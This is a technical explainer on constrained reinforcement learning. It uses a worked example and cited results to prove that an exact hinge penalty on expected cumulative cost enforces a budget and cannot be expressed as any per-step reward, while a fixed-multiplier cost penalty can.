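# Why an exact penalty on expected cumulative cost is not a per-step reward

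## The constrained problem and what an exact penalty is

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number at each step, the cost, which measures something the designers want to limit, such as a robot's collisions or fuel use. The designers then look for the policy with the most reward among those whose average total cost stays within a budget.

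An exact penalty is zero while the expected total cost is within the budget and grows in proportion to any excess. When the penalty's weight is above a certain finite value, the best policy for the penalised objective is also the best policy for the original constrained problem. A common first attempt is to use a fixed-multiplier penalty instead, which subtracts a weighted cost from the reward at every step. This penalises every unit of cost, including the units that the budget allows.

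### Constrained Markov decision processes

The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of a finite set of states and actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a distribution μ over first states, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later steps count for less. Every state-action pair has a reward r(s, a) and a cost c(s, a). A stationary policy π gives each action a probability π(a | s) that depends only on the current state. The two quantities of interest are averages over all the episodes that π produces:

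J_R(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]  and  J_C(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ].

With a budget d, the problem is to maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) states it in nearly this notation. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses ≥ to set a minimum for a second reward, which is the same problem with the sign of the cost reversed. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives an example outside robotics, in which a government must limit the spread of a virus while keeping the economy productive.

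Almost everything that follows rests on one change of variables. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often, with discounting, the policy visits each state-action pair:

ρ_π(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

Write the expectation in J_R as a sum over pairs, swap the order of the two sums, and the policy enters only through ρ_π:

J_R(π) = Σ_t γ^t Σ_{s,a} Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a) r(s, a) = Σ_{s,a} ρ_π(s, a) r(s, a).

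The same line with c in place of r gives J_C. Both are therefore linear in the occupancy measure. (Many authors, Szepesvári among them, multiply ρ by 1 − γ so that its entries sum to one. That only rescales J_R, J_C and d.)

They are not in general linear in the policy itself. Once an episode has more than one step, a change to the action probabilities in an early state also changes how often the agent reaches the later ones, and J_R becomes a curved function of those probabilities. Occupancy measures avoid the trouble because the set of all of them has a simple shape. As Szepesvári shows, a non-negative vector ρ is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when, for every state s,

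Σ_a ρ(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} ρ(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′).

In words, the discounted visits to a state equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. These equations are linear, so the set of occupancy measures is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two occupancy measures is also one. Each ρ gives a policy π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ_a′ ρ(s, a′), with any probabilities in states that ρ never reaches. A policy that remembers the whole episode therefore has no advantage here, since some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure and hence the same J_R and J_C. It also follows that a finite CMDP is a linear programme in ρ.

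Three more terms will come up throughout. The Lagrangian folds the constraint into the objective,

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d),

where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is a price per unit of cost, and λ* is its value at the constrained optimum. A policy gradient is the derivative of an objective with respect to the policy's parameters. Algorithms estimate it from sampled episodes, typically by what Belomestny and colleagues call the log-derivative trick, which weights the gradient of each action's log-probability by the reward that followed. A critic is a learned estimate of future reward or future cost from a given state; Belouadah and colleagues train one network for each.

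### A running example

Suppose each episode consists of a single decision. Action A has reward 1 and cost 1, action B has reward 0 and cost 0, and the budget is 0.3. A policy is the probability p of choosing A. Its occupancy measure puts p on A and 1 − p on B, so J_R = p and J_C = p. The constrained problem is to maximize p subject to p ≤ 0.3. The solution is p = 0.3, with an expected reward of 0.3.

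The example shares two features with the general case. First, the budget limits only the average cost. Under the optimal policy, three episodes in ten cost 1, more than three times the budget, and the other seven cost nothing. Second, the optimal policy has to randomise, because always choosing B earns nothing and always choosing A exceeds the budget. Szepesvári makes the same point with a two-state problem in which the policy is again a single number, the probability of staying in the left-hand state. If episodes start on the left with probability 0.8, the best feasible probability of staying there is 0.75 by his formula.

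The multiplier takes a little more work. Here

L(p, λ) = p − λ(p − 0.3) = (1 − λ)p + 0.3λ.

When 0 ≤ λ < 1, L is largest at p = 1, where it equals 1 − 0.7λ. When λ > 1, L is largest at p = 0, where it equals 0.3λ. Each maximum is an upper bound on the reward of any policy within the budget, because L is at least J_R for such a policy. The bound is tightest at λ* = 1, where it equals 0.3, the reward of the constrained optimum. Optimisation theorists call this equality strong duality. Because λ* = 1, raising the budget by 0.01 raises the optimal reward by 0.01.

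### The exact penalty theorem

Write the hinge as max(0, x), the function that is zero up to a threshold and rises in a straight line above it. The exact penalty objective with penalty weight κ is

P_κ(π) = J_R(π) − κ max(0, J_C(π) − d).

Let λ* be the multiplier at the constrained optimum of a finite CMDP in which at least one policy meets the budget. The theorem is that, for every κ > λ*, the stationary policies that maximise P_κ are exactly those that solve the constrained problem.

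Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, prove this for convex programmes in general, in an appendix, and their argument carries over to the CMDP almost word for word. Let π* be a solution of the constrained problem, and let π be any policy that breaks the budget, so that J_C(π) − d is positive. Then

J_R(π) − κ(J_C(π) − d) < J_R(π) − λ*(J_C(π) − d) = L(π, λ*) ≤ L(π*, λ*) = J_R(π*).

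The left-hand side is P_κ(π). The right-hand side is P_κ(π*), since π* is within the budget and incurs no penalty. So no policy that exceeds the budget can maximise P_κ. For policies within the budget, the hinge is zero and P_κ equals J_R, so the maximisers of P_κ are the solutions of the constrained problem.

The first inequality is strict because, when a policy's expected cumulative cost exceeds d, the hinge with weight κ subtracts more than the Lagrangian does with multiplier λ*. The next inequality, L(π, λ*) ≤ L(π*, λ*), follows from strong duality, which guarantees a single multiplier λ* for which π* maximizes the Lagrangian over all policies, including those that exceed the budget. Strong duality also gives the last equality, because it implies that either J_C(π*) = d or λ* = 0, and in both cases the term λ*(J_C(π*) − d) is zero.

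Strong duality needs convexity, and J_R is generally not concave in the action probabilities. Over occupancy measures, however, the objective and the constraint are linear and the set is convex. The result carries back to policies because every occupancy measure belongs to a stationary policy. Milosevic and colleagues also assume Slater's condition, that some point satisfies the constraint with strict inequality. Convex problems in general need an assumption of that kind, but for a linear programme it is enough that some policy meets the budget.

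In the running example, the penalised objective is p up to the budget of 0.3 and p − κ(p − 0.3) beyond it. Its slope is 1 below the budget and 1 − κ above it.

| Penalty weight κ | Value at p = 0 | Value at p = 0.3 | Value at p = 1 | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.65 | p = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | every p from 0.3 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.4 | p = 0.3 |

At κ = 0.5 the penalty is too small, and the best policy is the same as if there were no budget. At κ = 1 the slope above the budget is zero, so a policy that always chooses A scores as well as the constrained optimum. At κ = 2 the optimum is exactly p = 0.3, as it is at κ = 1.01 or κ = 1,000. The weight must therefore strictly exceed λ*.

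Sources differ slightly on whether κ may equal the threshold. Milosevic and colleagues write κ ≥ |λ| in their main theorem, but the appendix result it relies on assumes κ > λ*, and the weak inequality is not enough for a constraint that is linear in the occupancy measure, as here. Burke (1991), in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization*, distinguishes the two cases. At the threshold, the constrained optimum is still an optimum of the penalised problem, but the two sets of optima coincide only above it. If several multipliers fit the same optimum, the smallest sets Burke's threshold.

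The theorem takes the maximum over all stationary policies, and its conclusion can fail over a smaller set. If the policy must be deterministic, p can only be 0 or 1. The best choice within the budget is then p = 0, with reward 0, while the tightest Lagrangian bound is still 0.3. Strong duality therefore fails, and λ* is no longer the right threshold. With κ = 1.2, which is above λ*, always choosing A scores 1 − 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.16 and beats always choosing B. The penalty enforces the budget only once κ exceeds 1/0.7, or about 1.43. A neural network that cannot represent every stationary policy may run into the same problem, because the occupancy measures it can reach need not form a convex set. The theorem also does not guarantee that gradient ascent will find the maximum.

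### Why the square of the hinge is not exact

A natural thought is to square the hinge. The kink at the budget disappears, and small violations cost little while large ones cost a lot. On the running example the objective above the budget becomes p − κ(p − 0.3)², and setting the derivative to zero gives

p = 0.3 + 1/(2κ)

for any κ large enough to keep this below 1. At κ = 2 the optimum is p = 0.55, at κ = 10 it is 0.35, and at κ = 500 it is 0.301. The policy goes over the budget at every finite weight and reaches 0.3 only in the limit.

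The reason is the slope of the penalty at the boundary. A small overshoot x gains about λ*x in reward, where λ* is 1 here. The squared penalty subtracts κx², which is smaller than λ*x for small enough x, however large κ is, so some overshoot always increases the penalized objective. The plain hinge subtracts κx, which exceeds λ*x whenever κ > λ*. The exception is a budget that does not bind. In that case λ* is zero, so overshooting gains nothing and any positive weight is enough.

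Han and Mangasarian (1979), in *Exact Penalty Functions in Nonlinear Programming*, define penalties of the form αQ(v), where v measures the constraint violation and Q must have a positive, finite slope at zero. The function v² doesn't meet this requirement because its slope at zero is zero, but v + v² does because the linear term supplies the slope. A penalty that is flat inside the budget and sloped just outside it has a kink at the boundary, so it isn't differentiable there, which is where the optimum usually lies. Burke traces a long controversy over these penalties to that kink, which can prevent rapid convergence near the solution.

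Some current algorithms for CMDPs use a squared hinge together with another term that supplies the slope it lacks at the boundary. Belouadah and colleagues add one to a Lagrangian whose multiplier the algorithm adjusts during training. The effective weight on cost is then the learned multiplier plus a term proportional to the overshoot. This extra term vanishes at the boundary, where only the multiplier penalizes additional cost, so the squared hinge can speed up the return to the budget without changing the solution.

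### Where exact penalties come from

The idea is much older than safe reinforcement learning. In the history that closes his paper, Burke regards the big-M method of linear programming as the likely precursor, though he is not certain that it motivated the idea. The earliest result he knows of for nonlinear problems is Eremin's, from 1966. It applies to convex programmes, and the size of the multipliers sets the threshold, as in the theorem above.

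At almost the same time, Zangwill's *Non-Linear Programming Via Penalty Functions* (1967) described a method that penalises any point that violates the constraints. In the concave case, which includes linear programmes and so finite CMDPs, the method reduces the constrained problem to one unconstrained maximisation, or at most a finite sequence of them. Pietrzykowski extended exactness to strict local optima of non-convex problems in 1969. Han and Mangasarian then weakened his conditions, allowed any norm as the measure of violation, and tied the threshold to the dual norm of the multipliers. Their proof for the convex case uses essentially the chain of inequalities given above. The weak inequality is enough there because they prove only that the constrained optimum remains an optimum of the penalised problem. P3O, a policy-gradient algorithm from 2022, applied the same hinge penalty to CMDPs.

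Zangwill's version is useful in practice because nobody knows λ* before solving the problem. As Burke reports it, his threshold can be computed from any point that strictly satisfies the constraints. It is the difference between the optimal objective and the objective at that point, plus one, all divided by the point's slack in the tightest constraint. In the running example, always choosing B has reward 0 and slack 0.3, which gives (0.3 + 1)/0.3, or about 4.3. Any weight above 4.3 is large enough, although the true threshold is only 1. The optimal reward in the formula is also unknown, but an upper bound can replace it. No policy here can earn more than 1, so any weight above 2/0.3, or about 6.7, is large enough.

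## Proof that a weighted cost in the reward is a Lagrangian with a fixed multiplier

A fixed-multiplier penalty needs almost no new code. The designer chooses λ and runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on r − λc. If the trained robot still collides too often, the designer raises λ and trains again. The objective is the Lagrangian of the constrained problem with the multiplier fixed at λ, minus a constant that does not affect training.

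### The return of r − λc

The return is the expectation of a discounted sum. Sums and expectations are both linear, so the cost term separates from the reward term:

E[ Σ_t γ^t (r(s_t, a_t) − λc(s_t, a_t)) ]
= E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ] − λ E[ Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ]
= J_R(π) − λJ_C(π).

Multiplying out the Lagrangian gives

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) = J_R(π) − λJ_C(π) + λd.

Comparing the two lines,

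J_R(π) − λJ_C(π) = L(π, λ) − λd.

Once the designer has fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy. Subtracting it does not change which policies are best, the difference in objective value between any two policies, or the policy gradient. The proof does not assume convexity, so it also holds for neural networks, deterministic policies and policies with memory. It does assume that the budget applies to the same discounted sum of costs that enters the return.

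Spreading the budget d over the steps gives the reward r − λ(c − (1 − γ)d). Its return is exactly L(π, λ), because the weights (1 − γ)γ^t sum to one. The added amount, λ(1 − γ)d per step, is the same whatever the agent does, so training gives the same result as it would without it. If episodes can end early and the added amount stops when they do, it becomes a bonus for long episodes, which is not part of the Lagrangian and is unrelated to keeping to the budget.

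### The budget drops out of the training signal

The reward r − λc does not depend on the budget d, so two designers with budgets of 0.3 and 0.6 who pick the same λ will train their agents on the same objective. Each extra unit of expected cost lowers that objective by λ, whether the policy is below the budget or above it. A policy that already meets the budget therefore still scores higher if it cuts its cost further, as long as it loses less than λ in reward for each unit of cost it cuts.

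In the running example, J_R and J_C both equal p, the probability of choosing action A, so the return of r − λc is (1 − λ)p, a straight line in p through the origin.

| Multiplier λ | Value at p = 0 | Value at p = 0.3 | Value at p = 1 | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.5 | p = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | every p from 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.3 | −1 | p = 0 |

The agent exceeds the budget when λ is below 1 and uses none of it when λ is above 1. An exact penalty with weight 2 puts the maximum at p = 0.3, but a fixed multiplier of 2 puts it at p = 0 because it also penalizes the first 0.3 units of cost.

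*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) remarks that the solution of the Lagrangian problem converges to that of the constrained problem as λ increases. If the remark is about the best policy at each value of λ, this example contradicts it. As λ rises past 1, the best policy jumps from p = 1 to p = 0 and stays there. The policy p = 0 is within the budget but earns 0, while another policy within the budget earns 0.3.

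### Why the optimal multiplier is not enough

That leaves λ = 1, which is the optimal multiplier λ*. Every p then maximises the return of r − c, including the constrained optimum p = 0.3. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári shows that the same thing happens in every finite CMDP whose optimal policy has to randomise.

He argues that knowing λ* is not enough to replace the constrained problem with an ordinary one whose reward is r − λ*c. By strong duality, the constrained optimum maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, but other policies can maximise it too without solving the constrained problem. An ordinary problem with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic optimal policy. In the running example, the deterministic policies are p = 0 and p = 1, and both are optimal for r − λ*c, but neither solves the constrained problem. Whenever the constrained optimum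 has to randomise, the maximisers of r − λ*c include a line segment of occupancy measures, some with expected cost below the budget and others above it.

More training does not help. At λ = 1, both actions in the example have a return of exactly 0, so every sampled policy gradient is zero and the policy stays at its initial value. Training moves the policy to p = 1 at λ = 0.99 and to p = 0 at λ = 1.01.

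Szepesvári illustrates the difficulty with rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays the three moves with equal probability, every strategy gives Alice the same expected winnings, including always playing rock. Equal probabilities are still the right choice for her, because Bob could profit from any other strategy by changing his own. In a CMDP, the second player chooses λ to minimize the Lagrangian. If p = 1, the Lagrangian is 1 − 0.7λ, which this player can lower by raising λ. If p = 0, it is 0.3λ, which the player can lower by reducing λ. At p = 0.3 it equals 0.3 for every λ, so changing λ gains the second player nothing. When λ is fixed, the second player can no longer respond to the policy, and nothing distinguishes p = 0.3 from the other policies.

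### With an entropy bonus, one multiplier does work

This argument depends on ties, and many training objectives have none. To keep the agent exploring, designers often add a small bonus for the policy's entropy, which measures how random its choices are. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that with this bonus, the reward r − λ*c has exactly the same optimum as the constrained problem.

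Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour first show that a regulariser that is strictly concave in the action probabilities, as entropy is, is also strictly concave in the occupancy measure. (They subtract a strictly convex term, which is equivalent.) Under Slater's condition, strong duality makes the constrained optimum a maximiser of the regularised Lagrangian at λ*. It is the only maximiser, because a strictly concave function on a convex set has at most one. Without strict concavity, they could conclude only that the constrained optima are among the maximisers, as in Szepesvári's argument.

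The running example shows how this works. With an entropy weight of 0.1, the objective is

(1 − λ)p + 0.1 H(p), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Setting the derivative to zero gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = (1 − λ)/0.1, or

p = 1 / (1 + exp((λ − 1)/0.1)).

The jump at λ = 1 has become a smooth curve. At λ = 1 the policy is p = 0.5, because the two actions tie on r − c and entropy alone decides. At λ = 1.2 it is about 0.12. To obtain p = 0.3, the designer needs λ = 1 + 0.1 ln(0.7/0.3), or about 1.085. The reward r − 1.085c, together with the entropy bonus, then has the constrained optimum as its only maximiser. Anyone who claims that a weighted cost can never produce the constrained optimum is therefore wrong about regularised training. (The optimum in question is that of the regularised problem. It is p = 0.3 here with or without the bonus, but in a larger problem the bonus can shift it.)

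The difficulty is that 1.085 is not a number the designer could have written down in advance. For a general budget d, entropy weight β and reward R for action A, the right value is

λ* = R + β ln((1 − d)/d).

Tightening the budget to 0.2 raises λ* to about 1.139. If the budget instead stays at 0.3 but the environment changes so that A earns 1.1, the constrained optimum is still p = 0.3. The old reward with λ = 1.085 now gives p of about 0.54, which puts the expected cost far over the budget. A hinge with weight 2 would give p = 0.3 in all the cases with a budget of 0.3, since its weight only has to exceed λ*. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, who study how to infer a reward from an expert's behaviour, warn more generally that r − λ*c, even if recovered correctly, may not carry over to new dynamics or new constraints.

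A smaller entropy weight β also requires a more precise λ, because the curve of p against λ steepens towards the original jump as β shrinks. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 in λ changes p by about 0.02. At β = 0.01, the correct λ is about 1.0085, and a λ that is 0.01 too low gives a p of about 0.54.

### Methods that adjust the multiplier

A designer can find λ by training, measuring the expected cost and adjusting. The search at least has a clear direction, because the expected cost of the best policy cannot rise when λ does. Let π₁ be best at λ₁ and π₂ be best at a larger λ₂. Then

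J_R(π₁) − λ₁J_C(π₁) ≥ J_R(π₂) − λ₁J_C(π₂),
J_R(π₂) − λ₂J_C(π₂) ≥ J_R(π₁) − λ₂J_C(π₁).

Adding the two inequalities cancels the reward terms and leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)(J_C(π₁) − J_C(π₂)) ≥ 0, so J_C(π₂) is at most J_C(π₁). The proof also holds with an entropy bonus, which can be counted as part of J_R.

Reward Constrained Policy Optimization, or RCPO, performs this search within a single training run. The policy and its critic train on r − λc with the current λ. After measuring the cost of complete episodes, the algorithm updates the multiplier by

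λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η is a small step size. The budget, missing from the reward, comes back in this line. If measured cost is above d, λ rises, and if it is below, λ falls. The critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest of all, so that the policy has nearly adapted to each λ before λ changes much. At any one moment the agent is maximising a Lagrangian with a fixed multiplier. Over the whole run, though, the same action in the same state earns different rewards at different times, so RCPO does not train on a fixed reward.

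Tessler and colleagues compared RCPO with constant multipliers on six simulated robots, with average torque constrained to below 25%. The table gives torque and reward for four of the robots.

| Robot | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 100 | λ adjusted by RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94.4 | 32.8%, 16.5 | 2.4%, 11.7 | 24%, 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,989.5 | 13.87%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 26.7%, 1,547.1 |
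| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313.1 | 16.6%, 1,012.2 | 16.7%, 957.2 | 15.2%, 1,031.5 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3,364.1 | 13.6%, 823.5 | 17.8%, 266.1 | 25.2%, 591.6 |

A multiplier of 0.1 works tolerably on Ant, is too weak on Swimmer and removes all useful behaviour on HalfCheetah. This is good evidence that λ does not transfer between environments. It is weaker evidence against a fixed λ tuned for one robot, because the only other constant tested was 0.00001. HalfCheetah's torque was 40.8% at 0.00001 and 13.87% at 0.1, and a suitable multiplier could well lie in the wide range between those two constants. RCPO ended slightly over the limit on three of the six robots. On Walker2d, training without a penalty met the limit and earned more than five times as much reward as RCPO.

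Some of these results reflect poor optimisation rather than the objective. On a fifth robot, Humanoid, torque was 28.6% with no penalty and 30.5% with λ = 100. The inequality above shows that the best policies would not use more torque under a larger penalty, apart from a possible difference between the discounted torque in the reward and the average torque in the constraint, so training probably got stuck. Tessler and colleagues suggest that this can happen when a large fixed penalty outweighs the low rewards early in training and the policy learns to satisfy the constraint while ignoring the task.

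The difference between discounted and average torque also affects RCPO's convergence guarantee. RCPO uses the discounted cost in the reward only to guide the policy, and updates λ from the original constraint. It provably converges to a policy within the limit if every local minimum of the discounted cost also meets the original constraint, but the theorem does not guarantee that this policy has the most reward.

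PPO-Lagrangian combines PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, with a multiplier adjusted during training. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as gradient ascent on the Lagrangian in the policy and descent in λ. By the algebra above, the policy step uses r − λc as its reward. They ran it on the simulated robots of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), where a step costs 1 if it includes an unsafe interaction and the budget is 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. Averaged over 18 environments with three random seeds each, PPO-Lagrangian reduced the excess over the budget to 2.6% of unconstrained PPO's, but kept only 24% of the reward. On the four-legged robot its reward was close to zero. Their measure of violation is a hinge, max(0, J_C − d), which is zero below the budget.

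Whether λ should change slowly is disputed. Szepesvári simulated a problem with one state and two actions and found that with a slow λ the policy kept swinging between its two deterministic extremes. The running example behaves the same way. While λ is below 1, the policy moves to p = 1, where expected cost is 0.7 over budget, so λ rises. Once λ passes 1, the policy moves to p = 0, where expected cost is 0.3 under budget, so λ falls. The multiplier settles near 1, and the policy spends about 30% of the time at p = 1. Averaged over the run, expected cost equals the budget, but the final policy is likely to be one of the two extremes. Szepesvári recommends making λ change faster than the policy instead. If λ also has an upper limit, a multiplier that responds at once to each policy acts as a hinge. An entropy bonus also removes the swings, because it makes the policy respond smoothly to λ.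 A slow λ can then settle at 1.085 with the policy at p = 0.3.

Adjusting λ also introduces new settings, including its starting value and learning rate. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) say in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the P3O paper, that multiplier methods remain hard to use because they are sensitive to these two settings. RCPO's settings partly support this. Tessler and colleagues used the same pair for all six robots, but for a small grid world they started λ at 0.6 instead of 0 and used a learning rate 50 times larger.

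### When a fixed price is the right objective

Sometimes the designer wants a price rather than a budget. Suppose the reward is revenue, the cost is electricity, and the operator pays 0.4 units of revenue for each unit of electricity. Then r − 0.4c is profit. Action A makes a profit of 0.6, so the operator should want it in every episode, even though that exceeds the budget of 0.3. At an electricity price of 1.5, A would lose 0.5 each time, and the operator should never want it, however much of the budget remained. The budget d was only a guess at how much electricity was worth buying. The operator doesn't need that guess when the price is known, so it doesn't matter that d has dropped out. Charging for cost below the budget is also correct, because the operator pays for those units too.

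A fixed weight on cost works only if the designer knows the exchange rate between harm and reward, and that rate stays the same however much harm there is. Ray and colleagues doubt that safety requirements usually meet these conditions. They argue that there is generally a saturation point, marked by the budget, past which reducing the cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer. They offer this as a general observation, without measuring it. They also object that no formula converts a safety requirement into the right trade-off before training. That objection applies when the requirement is a limit, but an operator who knows the price of electricity already has the trade-off.

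Ray and colleagues' evaluation partly supports pricing. Besides the hinge, they report the average cost per step over all of training, and they defend counting every unit, even below the budget, by arguing that equal sums of cost typically carry equal risk. If that also holds for the finished policy, a collision below the budget does as much harm as one above it, and a constant price is a reasonable description of the harm. A constant price is less reasonable for motor torque if a motor wears out only above a certain load. So the choice depends on what the cost measures, and a designer can reasonably use a price for electricity and a budget for torque on the same robot.

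A designer can use the optimal multiplier to check a budget that is already set. In the running example without entropy, λ* = 1, so at the margin, a budget of 0.3 means giving up one unit of reward for each unit of cost prevented. The budget is too tight if the designer values preventing a unit of cost at 0.4 units of reward, and too loose if the designer values it at 1.5.

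## Proof that a hinge on expected cost is not any per-step reward

A fixed-multiplier penalty is the return of an ordinary reward, r − λc, but the exact penalty objective P_κ need not be the return of any per-step reward. Let r̃(s, a) be any per-step reward fixed before training, and let J_r̃ be its return. The strongest demand on r̃ is that J_r̃ equal P_κ for every policy. A weaker demand is that J_r̃ and P_κ rank any two policies in the same order, and the weakest is that they have the same set of optimal policies. In the running example with κ = 2, no reward meets even the weakest demand. In other problems, a reward can meet a weaker demand but not a stronger one.

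### The same value for every policy

Suppose that some policy π₁ has expected cost strictly below the budget and another, π₂, has expected cost strictly above it. Suppose also that J_r̃ equals P_κ for every policy. Rearranging the definition of P_κ gives

max(0, J_C(π) − d) = (J_R(π) − J_r̃(π)) / κ.

Both returns on the right are linear in the occupancy measure, so the hinge on the left would have to be linear in it too. Every point on the line segment from the occupancy measure of π₁ to that of π₂ is the occupancy measure of some policy, because the set of occupancy measures is convex. Expected cost rises at a constant rate along this segment and passes d partway, so the hinge is zero up to that point and positive after it. But a linear function that is zero on an interval of the segment is zero on all of it, so no such r̃ exists.

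The proof works for every κ > 0 and every reward r. Adding a constant to J_r̃ doesn't help, because the hinge would still have to be affine. The assumption about π₁ and π₂ can't be weakened. If no policy exceeds the budget, the hinge is always zero and r̃ = r works. If no policy falls below the budget, the hinge is J_C − d, and the reward r − κ(c − (1 − γ)d) has return P_κ.

The proof relies on the policies between π₁ and π₂. If the designer allows only deterministic policies in the running example, a reward of −0.4 for action A and 0 for action B reproduces P₂ exactly, because there are only two values to match.

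### The same ranking

Training compares policies, so a designer may care only about how they are ranked, not about their exact values. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, argue for judging a reward by its whole ranking, including the order of imperfect policies, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) use the same standard in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* to compare 17 ways of specifying an objective.

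In the running example, let a be the value of r̃ for action A and b its value for action B. The return is b + (a − b)p, which either rises with p, falls with p or stays constant. With κ = 2, the penalised objective rises from 0 at p = 0 to 0.3 at p = 0.3 and then falls to −0.4 at p = 1, so no choice of a and b gives its ranking of policies.

With κ = 0.5 the answer changes. The objective then keeps rising above the budget, only more slowly, so it ranks policies by p, exactly as the plain reward r does. This agreement depends on J_R and J_C being the same number in the example. To separate them, add a third action, M, with reward 0.6 and cost 0.3. Within the budget P_κ equals J_R, so r̃ must rank those policies as r does. Since returns are linear, that forces r̃ to be r, up to a positive factor and a constant, and therefore to rank all policies by J_R. Compare two policies that exceed the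 budget:

| Policy | J_R | J_C | Penalised objective at κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A half the time, M half the time | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.625 |
| A nine times in ten, B otherwise | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The penalised objective ranks the first policy higher and J_R ranks the second higher, so no reward can reproduce the penalised objective's ranking, even with a penalty this weak.

A theorem by Skalse and Abate extends the argument to larger problems. If a ranking depends only on several expected returns and some per-step reward reproduces it, then a weighted sum of the original rewards reproduces it too. For the hinge, we therefore need to check only rewards of the form w₁r + w₂c. Below the budget, cost does not affect the ranking, so w₂ must be zero. Above it, each unit of cost offsets κ units of reward, so w₂ must be −κw₁. No weights satisfy both conditions. The exception is a problem like the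 one with two actions, where J_R and J_C rise and fall together and the answer can depend on κ.

In a corollary in the same paper, Skalse and Abate show that no reward reproduces the ranking in the constrained problem itself either, where every policy that breaks the constraint ranks below every policy that meets it. The exceptions are degenerate cases, such as a constraint that every policy meets. P_κ depends only on the occupancy measure, and some stationary policy always maximises it. The intuition they suggest for results of this kind, that the best policy may need to remember what it has already collected, therefore does not explain the result for P_κ.

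### Mixtures, and rewards for whole episodes

A shorter argument rules out much more than per-step rewards. With κ = 2, always choosing B scores 0 and always choosing A scores −0.4. If the agent instead chooses at random before each episode, taking A with probability 0.3 and B otherwise, it scores 0.3, which is better than always choosing either one.

An expected reward cannot behave like that. Suppose the designer gives each possible episode a number g. The expected value of g under the mixture is 0.7 times its value under "always B" plus 0.3 times its value under "always A". If g matches the penalised objective for those two policies, the mixture gets

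0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (−0.4) = −0.12,

and not 0.3. For any other g, the mixture still lands between its two parts, or level with them if they tie.

Here g can be any function of the episode, including one that depends on the order of events, the total cost or the moment at which the total passed some limit. Letting the agent observe the cost it has incurred so far doesn't change the result, since a reward based on that record is still a function of the episode. Penalties on the cost of a single step or a single episode are different objectives. The argument assumes that g stays fixed while the policy varies, so it doesn't apply to an entropy bonus, which depends on the policy's own probabilities, or to a pseudo-reward, which *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023) recomputes from the current occupancy measure.

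The hinge violates the independence axiom of decision theory. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) uses this axiom to examine Richard Sutton's conjecture that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward. The paper begins with preferences between probability distributions over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Independence requires that anyone who prefers X to Y still prefers the mixture containing X when both are mixed with the same Z in the same proportion. For example, if you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin flip that gives you an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that gives you a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.

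The classical theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which Bowling and colleagues restate, is that a ranking comes from the expectation of some utility for histories exactly when it satisfies four axioms:

- completeness, so that the ranking compares any two distributions;
- transitivity, so that preferences do not run in circles;
- independence;
- continuity, so that some mixture of a better and a worse option ties with anything ranked between them.

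The utility can depend on the entire history, and the reward for a step is then the change in utility at that step. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, about delay, to obtain a reward that depends only on the latest step. The hinge already violates one of the first four axioms. With κ = 2, "always B" scores 0 and "always A" scores −0.4, so "always B" is preferred. Suppose each policy is mixed with "always B", with a weight of 0.3 on the original policy. The first mixture is still "always B" and scores 0, but the second is p = 0.3 and scores 0.3, so the preference reverses. The other three axioms hold because P_κ gives every distribution a number, and that number changes continuously along any mixture.

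Bowling and colleagues give a similar reversal for a CMDP with a hard constraint that the expected secondary reward be at least zero. The histories LL and RL each have reward 1 and secondary reward −1, while RR has reward 0 and secondary reward 1. An equal mixture of RL and RR ranks above LL because the mixture meets the constraint and LL does not. If each is then mixed equally with RR, both meet the constraint, and the one containing LL ranks higher because its expected reward is 0.5 and the other's is 0.25.

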